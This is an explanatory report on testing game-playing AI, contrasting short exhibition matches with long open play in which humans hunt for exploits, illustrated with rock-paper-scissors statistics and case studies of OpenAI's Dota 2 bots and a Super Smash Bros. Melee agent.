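# Exhibition matches and sustained human play as tests of game-playing AI

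## What an exhibition match measures and what repeated play adds

For decades, researchers have shown how good a game-playing program is by having it play a human champion. The checkers program Chinook took a world title from human players this way, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Later programs for Go, poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II played professionals in similar contests. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual evaluation as a few interactions with experts, typically with the goal of beating a professional. An exhibition match is a short staged contest of this kind between a program and chosen human players, usually one to ten games long.

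Weeks of open play differ from an exhibition match in that anyone may play the program as often as they like, save the games, look for odd behaviour and swap tips with other players. They may win by any means the rules allow. Adaptation testing means letting people do all this and recording whether they learn to win.

A program can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Some programs beat professionals in exhibition matches and later lost to amateurs who had found a weakness, while others withstood long probing. So a claim that a program is superhuman, meaning that it plays a game better than the best humans, needs to specify whether it covers ordinary play or play against people who are trying to exploit the program.

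### A program with a small flaw

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the difference in numbers. Score a win as 1 point, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and take a program that picks rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, at random and with no memory. From the human's side the results look like this:

| Human strategy | Wins | Ties | Losses | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
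| Each move a third of the time | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Always rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Always playing paper is the best response to this program, meaning the strategy that scores highest against that particular fixed opponent. A program's exploitability is how much a best response gains beyond what perfect play would allow. Perfect play in this game means choosing each move a third of the time, which loses nothing on average against any opponent, so the program's exploitability is the full 0.1 points a game that always playing paper wins.

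In games where one seat has an advantage, such as the dealer's in some forms of poker, researchers average over both seats. *Student of Games* (2021) gives the standard formula for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' average scores:

exploitability = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max over π₂′ of u₂(π₁, π₂′) ]

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and its exploitability is zero, if neither player can gain by switching strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to anyone, even an opponent who knows the full strategy.

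Sound play against a flawed program can badly understate the flaw. The player in the table's first row has perfect technique but only breaks even, so will never learn about the rock habit from the score, however long the match. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found something similar in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game. A near-perfect strategy beat a weak program that had learned by trial and error, but it won only 30% of what a best response could have won.

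Luck moves the result of a single game by about 0.82 points (one standard deviation), so a human would need many games to notice an edge of 0.1. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, uses a rule that also applies here: across n games, luck alone raises the average score by more than 1.64 × 0.82 / √n only about one time in twenty. Setting that threshold equal to 0.1 gives n ≈ 180. Even then, the paper player has only an even chance of exceeding it, and raising that chance to four in five takes about 420 games. Over ten games, which is long for an exhibition, the paper player expects to lead by a single point and finishes behind 28% of the time. At ten seconds a throw, 180 games take half an hour, whereas 180 games of StarCraft II, at around ten minutes each, would take thirty hours.

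Someone who counts the program's moves instead of tracking the score can detect the surplus of rock a little sooner, after about 135 games by the same one-in-twenty rule. Players can also pool their counts, so twenty people who play seven games each have as much evidence as one person who plays 140. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because real players do not know to look for rock, and anyone who checks many possible patterns needs more games to rule out coincidence.

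Small, noisy samples also hamper programs that try to predict people's moves. The blog post *what writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me* (2025) describes a program the author wrote at school, which predicted each throw from the one before. It did badly against the author's friends, which the author attributes to noise and too few rounds rather than clever opponents.

People are also better at finding some patterns than others. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had participants play bots that followed stable patterns. The participants readily exploited simple tendencies in how a bot changed its throw from one round to the next, but did poorly against more sophisticated patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which draws on data from 411 of these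 players, reports that leading language models won more often than people did, and against more complex bots. Another kind of tester may therefore easily find a flaw that human testers miss in 300 rounds.

An exploit is a repeatable way of beating a program by using a specific flaw in it rather than by playing the game better. The paper trick is a very mild exploit, but one in a game like Go can win nearly every time, so a handful of games is enough to confirm it. Finding it takes longer than confirming it, because someone first has to steer play into positions that ordinary games rarely reach.

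### Three kinds of strength

A program's strength can mean its average score against typical opponents, its results against the best players when they face it unprepared, or its results against players who have studied it. The rock-heavy program breaks even with a crowd whose throws are evenly spread and with an expert who plays the textbook strategy, but it loses to anyone who has read its statistics.

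A ladder, an online ranking system that pairs players of similar rating, estimates a program's average strength against typical opponents near its own level. Dota 2 and StarCraft II rank players by a matchmaking rating, or MMR, though the two games' scales are not comparable. These ratings descend from the Elo system used in chess. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) gives the chance that A beats B as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(a − b))), where a and b are the two ratings and α sets the scale. Each player has a single rating, and the prediction depends only on the difference between the two. If one player always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors, and they all play each other equally often, they end up with equal ratings. The formula then predicts an even contest in every pairing, although each pairing has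 a certain winner.

Ladder games can also hide the program's identity. DeepMind used anonymous accounts when it put its StarCraft II program AlphaStar on the public ladder. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues state in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that these conditions do not directly measure how far opponents could exploit the program under repeated play.

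An exhibition match uses very few games to estimate a program's strength against top players who have had little or no chance to study it. An open challenge, in which anyone may play repeatedly, is the only one of these formats that gives direct evidence of strength against players who have studied the program. It gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is, because players may miss exploits. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how many people tried, how long they spent, what access they had to the program, and how motivated they were.

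A program that wins by more on average can also be easier to exploit. Lanctot and colleagues compared 43 rock-paper-scissors bots, most of them entries to programming competitions, in matches of 1,000 throws. PhasenBott won by an average of 232 points against a randomly drawn opponent, but lost by 112 to the bot that did best against it. Shofar averaged only 152 points but lost by 17 at worst. PhasenBott would therefore rank higher on a ladder, while Shofar would be the safer choice against a hostile opponent.

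Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They propose measuring how much training another program needs before it learns to win. For human challengers, the equivalent is how many players and hours it took to find the exploit, and how hard it is for the next person to copy.

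### The human learns and the program does not

Most programs are released frozen, meaning that their learned parameters do not change while people play them. Human players, however, can learn from each game. When a player finds a trick that works against a frozen program, it tends to keep working, both for that player and for everyone the player tells.

Freezing one player's strategy also makes the other player's problem much simpler. Timbers and colleagues note that the game becomes a single-player task, because the fixed opponent is now part of the environment, like the layout of a maze. The other player can then search for a best response by trial and error. People who play a frozen program night after night do this search slowly, by hand, using what they already know about the game. A champion in an exhibition match can do the same, but has perhaps three or five games.

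A program can be frozen and still have no exploitable weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that chooses each throw at random with equal probability never changes its strategy, but opponents can't gain an advantage over it. Repeated play exposes a weakness only if training left one in the program.

### Why self-play can leave flaws in place

Many of the best-known programs learned largely by self-play, playing copies or past versions of themselves. This removes some weaknesses, because a copy that finds one can win by exploiting it, and training then corrects it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play will tend to have found the easy exploits already.

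The rock-heavy program shows how the process can go wrong. A copy trained against it until it finds the best response will always play paper. The next copy learns to beat that by always playing scissors, the next by always playing rock, and the one after that returns to paper. Each version beats the one before, but every version after the first loses a full point a game to its own best response, ten times as much as the original program loses to its best response.

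The problem is non-transitivity, a cycle in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as assuming that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Cycles violate this assumption. Hidden information and simultaneous moves make cycles common, but cycles can occur without them. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if a chain of best responses settles, it has reached a Nash equilibrium, but also gives an example of a game where both players see everything and the chain never settles.

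Idealised versions of self-play escape the cycle. In fictitious play, each new version trains against the average of all its predecessors instead of only the latest. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, cite the classic result that in two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium. In the toy game, the equilibrium is an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, which is perfect play.

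That guarantee assumes a good enough best response at every step and as many steps as needed. In a large game, each step is a training run, the best response is whatever a neural network learned, and developers stop when they run out of money or time. Training may never have included the positions where an exploit works.

A convergence proof appears to be a poor guide to how exploitable the finished program will be. Developers still have to measure exploitability, which nobody can do exactly in Go or StarCraft II. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) trained seven algorithms on five games small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. Across 7,000 runs, algorithms based on theories with convergence proofs did not outperform well-tuned generic learning methods in plain self-play. The ranking may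 not hold elsewhere, because four of the five games were variants of tic-tac-toe and small-board Hex, and the experiment covered only one algorithm based on each of the convergent theories.

### Do cycles fade as players improve?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) make a serious argument in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that all this matters less at high levels of skill. They propose that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling at each level. The shape is narrow at the bottom because the very worst strategies all lose. It is wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrows again near the top, where skill outweighs style. If they are right, self-play might cycle between strategies without improving early in training, but a strong enough program should beat nearly everyone weaker.

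The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, players use their early stones to encode which strategy they are following, then win or deliberately lose according to a prearranged table. No one trying to win would play this way, which illustrates that the longest cycles occur among strategies that are not very good.

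To test this, the team built about 1,000 players per game, mostly from standard search methods set to different strengths, and found the predicted shape in games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern among human players on the website Lichess: cycling peaks at middling ratings, where most players are, and declines towards the top.

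But neither sample includes an opponent built to beat one particular frozen program. The chess players were trying to play well in general, and most of the search programs were designed to. A narrow specialist could lose to almost everybody, and so rank low on the spinning top by any average measure, yet still beat the program at its tip. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who looks dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet. Czarnecki and colleagues qualify their picture by mentioning the exploits that people found in OpenAI's Dota 2 program and arguing that cycles may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for humans. Three years later Wang and colleagues reported such a cycle in full-size Go, involving a program far stronger than any professional.

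## OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot, 2017

In August 2017 OpenAI took a Dota 2 bot to Seattle for The International, the game's annual world championship. Over five days the bot won 27 of 30 recorded games against current and former professionals. OpenAI then let tournament visitors play the bot, and they found several ways to beat it. Both tests used nearly the same program in the same week, so differences in the results mostly reflect who was playing and what they were trying to do.

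### The one-lane game

A full game of Dota 2 has two teams of five players, each controlling one "hero" with special abilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes small computer-controlled units called creeps, which stream from each base towards the enemy's and attack whatever they meet. Players collect gold from creeps and spend it on items. Defensive towers along the creeps' route shoot at enemies in range.

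The bot played a much smaller, one-on-one version of the full game. According to *The Dota 2 Bot Competition* (2021), each side has a single hero and creeps appear only in the middle lane. A player wins by killing the enemy hero twice (a dead hero returns after a short wait) or by destroying the enemy's tower in that lane. If neither happens within ten minutes, the player with more kills wins, and Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* gives the number of creeps finished off as the tiebreak. A player who can't beat the bot in a fight can therefore attack its tower instead.

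Both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend, whose main weapon is the raze, a burst of magic that lands a fixed distance in front of him. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that the bot could play only this match-up, which rewards the precise timing bots are good at. The bot read the state of the game through a programming interface rather than from a screen, and it reacted in 67 milliseconds. OpenAI (2018) acknowledged that such differences from humans matter most in one-on-one play.

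The bot learned by self-play, but OpenAI also wrote a few dozen item builds (sets of items to buy) for it to use. OpenAI separately trained its opening manoeuvre, in which it walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down.

### Thirty games in five days

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, published on 16 August 2017, lists the matches in date order. The scores below give the bot's wins first. Of all players, 99.99% have an MMR below 7,500.

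| August 2017 | Opponent | MMR | Score | Version of the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 | Blitz (former professional) | 6,200 | 3–0 | Monday's |
| Monday 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 | Monday's |
| Monday 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 | Monday's |
| Wednesday 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 | Two versions, both with new training |
| Thursday 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 | Thursday's, after more training |
| Thursday 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 1–2 | Wednesday's |
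| Friday 11 | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 | Friday's, which beat Thursday's in 60% of games |

Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell nearby, and its owner can use the charges to recover health. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it misjudged this one because it had never played anyone with an early wand. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast interview with two of the developers, Greg Brockman recalled that Pajkatt had sensed this weakness and tested it to see what would happen. So a professional can find an exploit within three games, at least if it is one he thinks to try.

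The developers stayed up that night to add the early wand to the bot's list of builds, and they restarted training on Tuesday morning. By Wednesday lunchtime, the new version had begun taking what looked like needless damage at the start of the game. OpenAI's semi-professional tester tried to exploit this and lost five times before he worked out how. The bot was luring him into attacking, a tactic that had worked in self-play because other copies of the bot attacked when it looked weak.

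Arteezy was due at four o'clock. The developers wrote code that ran Monday's bot for the first wave of creeps and then switched to the new one, and they finished it twenty minutes before he arrived. Meanwhile they left the new version training, and within three hours it had learned to counter the bait, which made the habit useless. Arteezy lost three games to the stitched-together bot and the rest to the newly trained one. Sumail and Dendi each met a later version again. (Guinness World Records credits one version with beating both of them, but OpenAI's own list contradicts this.)

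Nobody in these matches played the same version of the bot more than seven or eight times. Its ten straight wins over Arteezy are still good evidence about ordinary play, because a bot that won 74% of its games against him would win ten in a row only about one time in twenty. The two wins over Dendi on the main stage are weak evidence by themselves, because an evenly matched player would win both games one time in four. Nextgov's *For the First Time, AI Crushed a Professional Dota 2 Player* (2017) reported that Dendi lost the first game in under ten minutes and surrendered a few minutes into the second. A forum post by the writer gwern quotes an observer named Cook, who thought Dendi seemed not to have seen the bot before.

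Sumail's three extra games are harder to interpret. Monday's opponents had all agreed that he would work out how to beat the bot, and Arteezy also thought he could. After losing six games to Thursday's version, Sumail called it unbeatable. But he also played Wednesday's version, which had just swept Arteezy, and OpenAI's note that "he goes 2–1" appears to mean that he won two of those three games. Thursday's version may have been harder to beat because it had trained for an extra day. Szymon Sidor, the other developer in the interview, recalled that each day's bot would not have been good enough for the next day's opponent. Or Sumail may have learned from his other games that day. Nine games are too few to tell. If the two versions were equally hard to beat, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that both of his wins came against Wednesday's version.

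The public heard little of this at first. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement published on the day of the Dendi match, described the bot as undefeated over the previous week against many top professionals, including Sumail. Elon Musk, who backed OpenAI, went further in a tweet quoted by Morris (2017), calling the bot the "first ever to defeat world's best players in competitive eSports".

### A thousand games by any means

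OpenAI also set up a room of about 50 computers running the bot at the tournament, where players tried to beat it by any means possible in more than 1,000 games. According to press reports of what seems to be the same event, Valve, the maker of Dota 2, offered 50 cosmetic outfits for Shadow Fiend as prizes for beating the bot. The technology site htxt.co.za reported that the challenge opened after Dendi's match and that winners had claimed every prize by the end of the night. If each prize required a separate win, visitors won at least 50 games, or roughly one in twenty. Dot Esports found the wins impressive because the players who worked out the bot's weaknesses were not professionals.

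OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three types.

Creep pulling lets a player win by destroying the bot's tower. The player goes behind the bot's outer towers to where its creeps spawn and gets them to give chase as soon as they appear, so they follow the player instead of marching to the front. The player collects each new wave the same way until dozens of creeps are trailing behind. The player's own creeps then meet little resistance in the lane, so they reach the bot's tower and gradually wear it down. The player never has to win a fight against the bot. One of the prize winners told other players that the general strategy was to take the first tower.

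Another method is to start with two cheap items: Orb of Venom, which slows enemies the hero hits, and Wind Lace, which makes the hero faster. A player who buys both is much faster than the bot at level 1 and can chase it down for an early kill. Winning takes two kills, so the player then has to use the head start to kill the bot again.

The last method is to kill the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in a short time. OpenAI noted that this takes a lot of skill, and the players who managed it had MMRs of 6,000 to 7,000. An MMR of 5,500 is around the 99th percentile.

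Creep pulling and the speed items relied on the bot's blind spots, and someone could copy either trick from a description without becoming much better at Dota. Landing several razes in a row is closer to outplaying the bot, so it's hardly an exploit in the strict sense, although OpenAI listed it as one. It may also have relied on a flaw, because the players who did it had lower ratings than Arteezy and Sumail, who lost nearly all their games. Perhaps the bot defended poorly against very early aggression. The players may also just have had many attempts, and OpenAI didn't publish how many each success took.

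Some odd tactics failed against the bot. The Dota personality SirActionSlacks, for example, tried to distract it with a rush of couriers, the animals that carry items to heroes.

Professionals kept playing the bot after the tournament, and dozens of them used it for training. By November, Brockman and Sidor knew of one who had played hundreds of games and was winning 20% or 30% of them (their recollections differed). When asked whether this player had found ways to exploit the bot, Sidor said the player had become essentially as good as the bot at what it does. Sidor also thought that professionals had little interest in looking for tricks, because they mainly wanted to improve at the game. The visitors in Seattle were playing for prizes and were willing to use tricks.

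The claim that the bot was superhuman held up fairly well for ordinary play in this one match-up, since a professional with hundreds of games of practice still lost most of the time. But people looking for exploits beat the bot within a day.

### How OpenAI repaired the bot

OpenAI concluded that situations very different from those in training could still confuse the bot. Sidor said the team had expected exploits because a bot can learn only from what its training environment lets it experience. In training, copies of the bot presumably did not often walk behind each other's towers to collect creeps, and they could not encounter an item build that was missing from the list.

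The wand repair dealt with a gap of this second kind. The developers randomly included an early wand in some training games, and the bot played both with it and against it. By Thursday, Sumail had noticed that the bot was casting razes from places where he couldn't see it. A spell cast out of the enemy's sight adds no charge to the enemy's wand. The developers hadn't known about this rule, but the bot had learned to exploit it through self-play.

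Randomisation is a more general fix, because the developers don't need to know exactly what is missing from training. *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Peng, 2018) describes an early exercise in which the program had to hunt a human-controlled hero around a circular island without being killed. People escaped easily because they moved differently from the opponents in training. The developers then changed the training so that heroes sometimes moved faster or slower than normal, or briefly couldn't walk, and the program began to beat people regularly.

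OpenAI used the same remedy later, when a test player was consistently beating the one-on-one bot. It increased the randomisation in training, and the test player started to lose. The account is one sentence long and includes no game counts or description of how the tester had been playing. The extra randomisation may have fixed a particular weakness or made the bot stronger in general. Some of the improvement could also have come from longer training.

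In its post of 16 August, OpenAI wrote that fixing the remaining one-on-one exploits would be similar to fixing the wand problem. That is plausible for Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, since the developers could add another early purchase to the list and train on it. Randomising movement speed had evidently not been enough to prepare the bot for this opening, so it probably needed specific practice.

Creep pulling differs from the wand problem because there is no item to add. The bot's copies could in principle have pulled creeps during self-play, but the tactic takes a long series of unusual actions before it pays off. Berner and colleagues note that the longer the series, the less likely a program is to explore it thoroughly by chance. The developers might have had to write a scripted opponent that pulls creeps, or start some training games with the creeps already giving chase. Both seem feasible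 for a team that had already written a scripted Dota bot, but either would take more work than adding a line to a list. To deal with the razes, the bot needed to get better at dodging them or judging the danger, and more training against aggressive openings might have achieved this.

More seriously, OpenAI's statement covers only the exploits that people had already found. Brockman described much of the team's work as identifying exploits and making small tweaks to fix them. This works well for known exploits but gives little idea of how many others remain. Another thousand games against a repaired bot would have been a good test, but OpenAI moved on to the five-player game and reported no such rematch. It conceded in the same post that five-player Dota would need a system able to handle strange situations it had never seen. When OpenAI (2019) announced a public test of that later system,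 it wrote that it had known the one-on-one bot "would be exploitable through clever strategies".

### The Melee agent that fell off the stage

A program for a fighting game had failed in a similar but cruder way six months earlier. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a program to play Super Smash Bros. Melee, in which players try to knock each other off a stage. Like the Dota bot, it could play only one match-up, with both sides using the character Captain Falcon, always on the same stage. The researcher Irpan noted the resemblance at the time in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*.

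After two weeks of training against old copies of itself, the program did well at two major tournaments against every professional willing to face it. The published results cover ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. The program came out ahead against each of them, with 65 knockouts and 36 lives lost in total. A tournament game ends after four knockouts, so the record for about half of the players amounts to roughly one game. The program also reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for humans. Firoiu and colleagues call this the main criticism of their agents.

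One player then found that he could beat the program by crouching at the edge of the stage. The program did not attack, behaved oddly and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that it had never encountered such a strategy because it had only played old copies of itself. Some of their earlier programs had learned a similar tactic against the game's built-in computer opponent. They stood near the edge and let the opponent hit them once, so that its follow-up attack missed and carried it off the stage to its death.

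To fix this, the team trained against more varied opponents. Six networks, each playing a different character, played one another for several days. These networks did not show the odd behaviour, and when the team trained further networks against them, none found a similarly degenerate way to win. Firoiu and colleagues "tentatively declare that weakness resolved". This evidence is weaker than further tournament play would have been, because it comes mostly from other networks. The original program had also played copies of itself for two weeks, apparently without any of them trying the crouch, which a human player then found.

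## OpenAI Five and its four-day public test, 2018–2019

OpenAI gave the one-on-one bot's successor, OpenAI Five, a much larger public test. It played the five-a-side game, in which a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building deep inside the enemy's base. A separate copy of one neural network controlled each hero. Berner and colleagues trained the program by self-play, against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. In the final version, both sides had to choose from 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and could not use items that let one player control several units at once.

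### The staged matches

On 5 August 2018 the program played a best-of-three "benchmark" match in front of an audience. Its opponents were Blitz, who had lost to the one-on-one bot a year earlier, and four other players. OpenAI (2018) placed these five players in the top 0.05% of Dota players, and four of them had played professionally. The program won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For a third game, OpenAI let the audience pick the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. The program's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before play began, and it lost the game.

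PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* pointed out several weaknesses in the games the program won. Humans could often escape by turning invisible. The program placed its wards, which let a team see part of the map, where they were useless. When a player blocked a hero's path with Fissure, a spell that raises a wall across the ground, the hero stood still.

Berner and colleagues list the program's major matches, including several that OpenAI held in private. The scores below give the program's wins first.

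| Date | Opponent | Setting | Score | Game lengths in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Blitz and four others | Public | 2–1 | Won 22, 25; lost 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | 1–2 | Won 17; lost 49, 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Public | 0–1 | Lost 52 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Chinese all-star team | Public | 0–1 | Lost 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Private | 3–0 | Won 49, 48, 32 |
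| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | 4–0 | Won 24, 25, 28, 26 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Private | 3–0 | Won 17, 32, 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Public | 2–0 | Won 38, 21 |

In August 2018, every OpenAI Five win took 25 minutes or less and every loss took more than 35. Berner and colleagues explain that earlier versions looked for big group fights instead of gathering resources, so they won quickly if the fights went well but had no way to recover if they fell behind. A team that survived the early attacks therefore had a good chance of winning. Team Secret lost its first game in 17 minutes and won the next two on the same day, so its players may have worked this out during the match.

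The two losses later that month, at The International, are hard to compare with the benchmark win because OpenAI had changed the rules in between. Players had complained that each hero had its own invulnerable courier to deliver items, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in contests between humans and AI. On 18 August OpenAI switched to the normal single courier and stopped the program from observing some information that OpenAI labelled "cheating", which left only a few days to train under the new conditions. The developers also spent the last days before the event hurriedly changing the training settings by hand, which Berner and colleagues include in a list of bloopers. Still, the team had already suspected that the program was not as good as the best humans.

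### Twelve wins in a row

The program didn't lose another listed match game. OpenAI credited the turnaround to eight times as much training compute. The version that played in April beat the August version in 99.9% of games, although they played on an updated edition of Dota 2 that the August version had never trained on.

OG had won The International in 2018. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, the team opened the series with heroes such as Riki, who can turn invisible, to try to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and unpredictable play. The strategy failed. Dotabuff (2019) reported that the program kept paying gold to revive its dead heroes immediately, which most human players would consider wasteful so early in a game. This kept all its heroes on the map, and they won fights through very good split-second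 decisions about whom to attack and when to retreat.

The twelve straight wins from October onwards are much stronger evidence than the two over OG. A program that won 78% of its games against teams like these would win twelve in a row only about one time in twenty. But the teams were playing an unfamiliar version of Dota. A commenter in a discussion archived by gwern pointed out that professionals had little reason to practise with 17 heroes when the tournaments that paid them used the full game. OG was also no longer the best team in the world. Irpan (2019) cited a ranking that put it eleventh.

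The public record was also incomplete at the time. Irpan's account of the OG event mentions three earlier private series, all 2–0 wins for the program. The full list includes more wins from those three series and the private defeat by Team Secret. The program won 13 of its 17 games against the seven teams it met after the benchmark.

In an interview after the match, the OG player N0tail said that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five. He thought OG would start winning "very very reliably" over fifty games. Irpan, writing before the public test, expected someone to find a trick that the program couldn't handle, because so many people would be trying.

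### Why OpenAI opened the Arena

Berner and colleagues accept that beating the world champions once does not prove a program can handle everything a community of players might try. OpenAI wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could consistently beat OpenAI Five, so it let anyone play against the program, or alongside it as a teammate, from 18 to 21 April 2019. The event, called OpenAI Five Arena, was scheduled to be open for 78 hours.

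The four-day test was adaptation testing in most respects. Players could sign up with their ordinary game accounts and play as often as they liked, and a public leaderboard showed the results. Players discussed weaknesses on Reddit and dedicated Discord servers, according to ONE Esports, a gaming news site.

The public played against a frozen copy of the program. In a Reddit question-and-answer session during the test, which gwern archived, the developers said they had exported the copy a few days earlier and probably wouldn't replace it. Human games would have made little difference to the program's training anyway, because all the play in the Arena up to that point amounted to less data than the program generated in about a minute of self-play.

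Challengers could learn about the program's weaknesses from the same session. The developers confirmed that it was poor at placing wards, and one thought it had been better at this the previous August. They also agreed with a player who said it couldn't see the area covered by certain spells, including Fissure, which creates a wall. It could detect the wall only when its heroes tried to walk somewhere and had to take an unexpected route. Eight months earlier, PC Gamer had described how this visibly affected the program's play.

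### What 7,257 games showed

The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 different teams.

Humans abandoned 3,140 games, sometimes as soon as both sides had picked their heroes, and OpenAI counted all of these as wins for the program. Excluding them raises the program's loss rate from 0.6% to about 1.0%, or 42 of 4,117 games. Neither rate is clearly the right one. The humans would probably have lost most of the abandoned games, but a few ended for technical or personal reasons, and teams that quit after an unfavourable selection of heroes hadn't really tested the program.

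Press reports sometimes mix up these counts. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs the program's 4,075 wins, a count that excludes abandoned games, with a 99.4% win rate that includes them. Its headline also applies the 99.4% to players, although that figure is the share of games the program won. The share of teams that never beat it was 99.1%. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 42 teams beat the program, when 29 teams won a total of 42 games.

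The average team played only 2.3 games, about as many as OG did. The Arena allowed repeated play, but for most teams it was closer to a short exhibition match. Teams that won at least once seem to have played more. GamesBeat reports a 24% win rate for this group. If that figure pools all their games, these 29 teams played about 175 games, or six each. This doesn't prove that practice helped, because a team that plays more games has more chances to win one, and a team that wins has more reason to continue.

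GamesBeat counted 115 players who beat the program in competitive mode. Their average matchmaking rating (MMR) was 6,500, well above the 99th percentile of Dota players.

### From the first win to ten in a row

Nobody beat the program for the first six hours and nine minutes. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, got the first human win after 459 games, in a game that took 45 minutes. ONE Esports mentions allegations of cheating around this win but gives no details. WIN.gg reports that only three teams won in the program's first 1,000 games.

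The remaining 6,257 games produced 26 more winning teams, or about four per 1,000 games, which is close to the early rate of three per 1,000. These totals do not show thousands of people steadily getting better at beating the program by sharing notes, although three early winning teams are too few to rule out some improvement, perhaps even a doubling.

One team clearly did learn. It won ten games, nearly a quarter of all human wins, and ONE Esports describes the ten as a winning streak. Luck can't plausibly explain this. Even if all 3,193 teams had played ten games each, with a 30% chance of winning each game, there would be only about a one-in-fifty chance that any of them would win all ten.

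### How split-pushing worked

The most detailed account of the ten wins comes from ONE Esports rather than from the players. It says they consistently used split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in one part of the map while avoiding the enemy's main group.

The Dota 2 map has three lanes, and each team's creeps march down all of them. OpenAI Five relied heavily on grouping its heroes, winning a large fight and then destroying buildings. The human team refused to fight and instead advanced along a lane, attacked buildings and ran away when the program's heroes came.

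This alone might not have been enough, because five heroes attacking together can destroy a base faster than one or two can. The players therefore also killed the program's creeps before they reached the human base. Dota 2 has a rule, known as backdoor protection, that makes buildings much harder to damage when attackers arrive without creeps, so the program's heroes could reach the base but struggled to destroy it.

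Invisibility helped the humans escape ambushes and reach buildings unseen. They also bought items suited to damaging buildings. Once they had cleared a way to the Ancient, they could destroy it quickly because the program reacted poorly to the threat. Like the visitors who pulled creeps away from the one-on-one bot in 2017, they won by attacking buildings, without having to outfight the program.

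The program had its biggest advantages in fights. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical human, and received all the information visible to its team at once, while people have to click around the map to see it. A Motherboard article quoted in *Leveling the Playing Field* compared the program to a whole team with "programmable mice and telepathy". These advantages mattered much less against split-pushing.

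Self-play may also have given the program too little practice against this style, because copies that tend to fight as a group rarely face opponents who avoid fights. At one stage of training, its heroes had learned to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who approached. The developers responded by assigning heroes to lanes and penalising them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested that this made little difference. One developer said in the Reddit session that the program underestimated how well its group attacks would work against humans, since it had only played itself.

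Other gaps came from parts of the program that did not learn, such as the developers' fixed rules for buying items. In a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, Greg Brockman of OpenAI acknowledged that more training would not fix these scripted parts, but said the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

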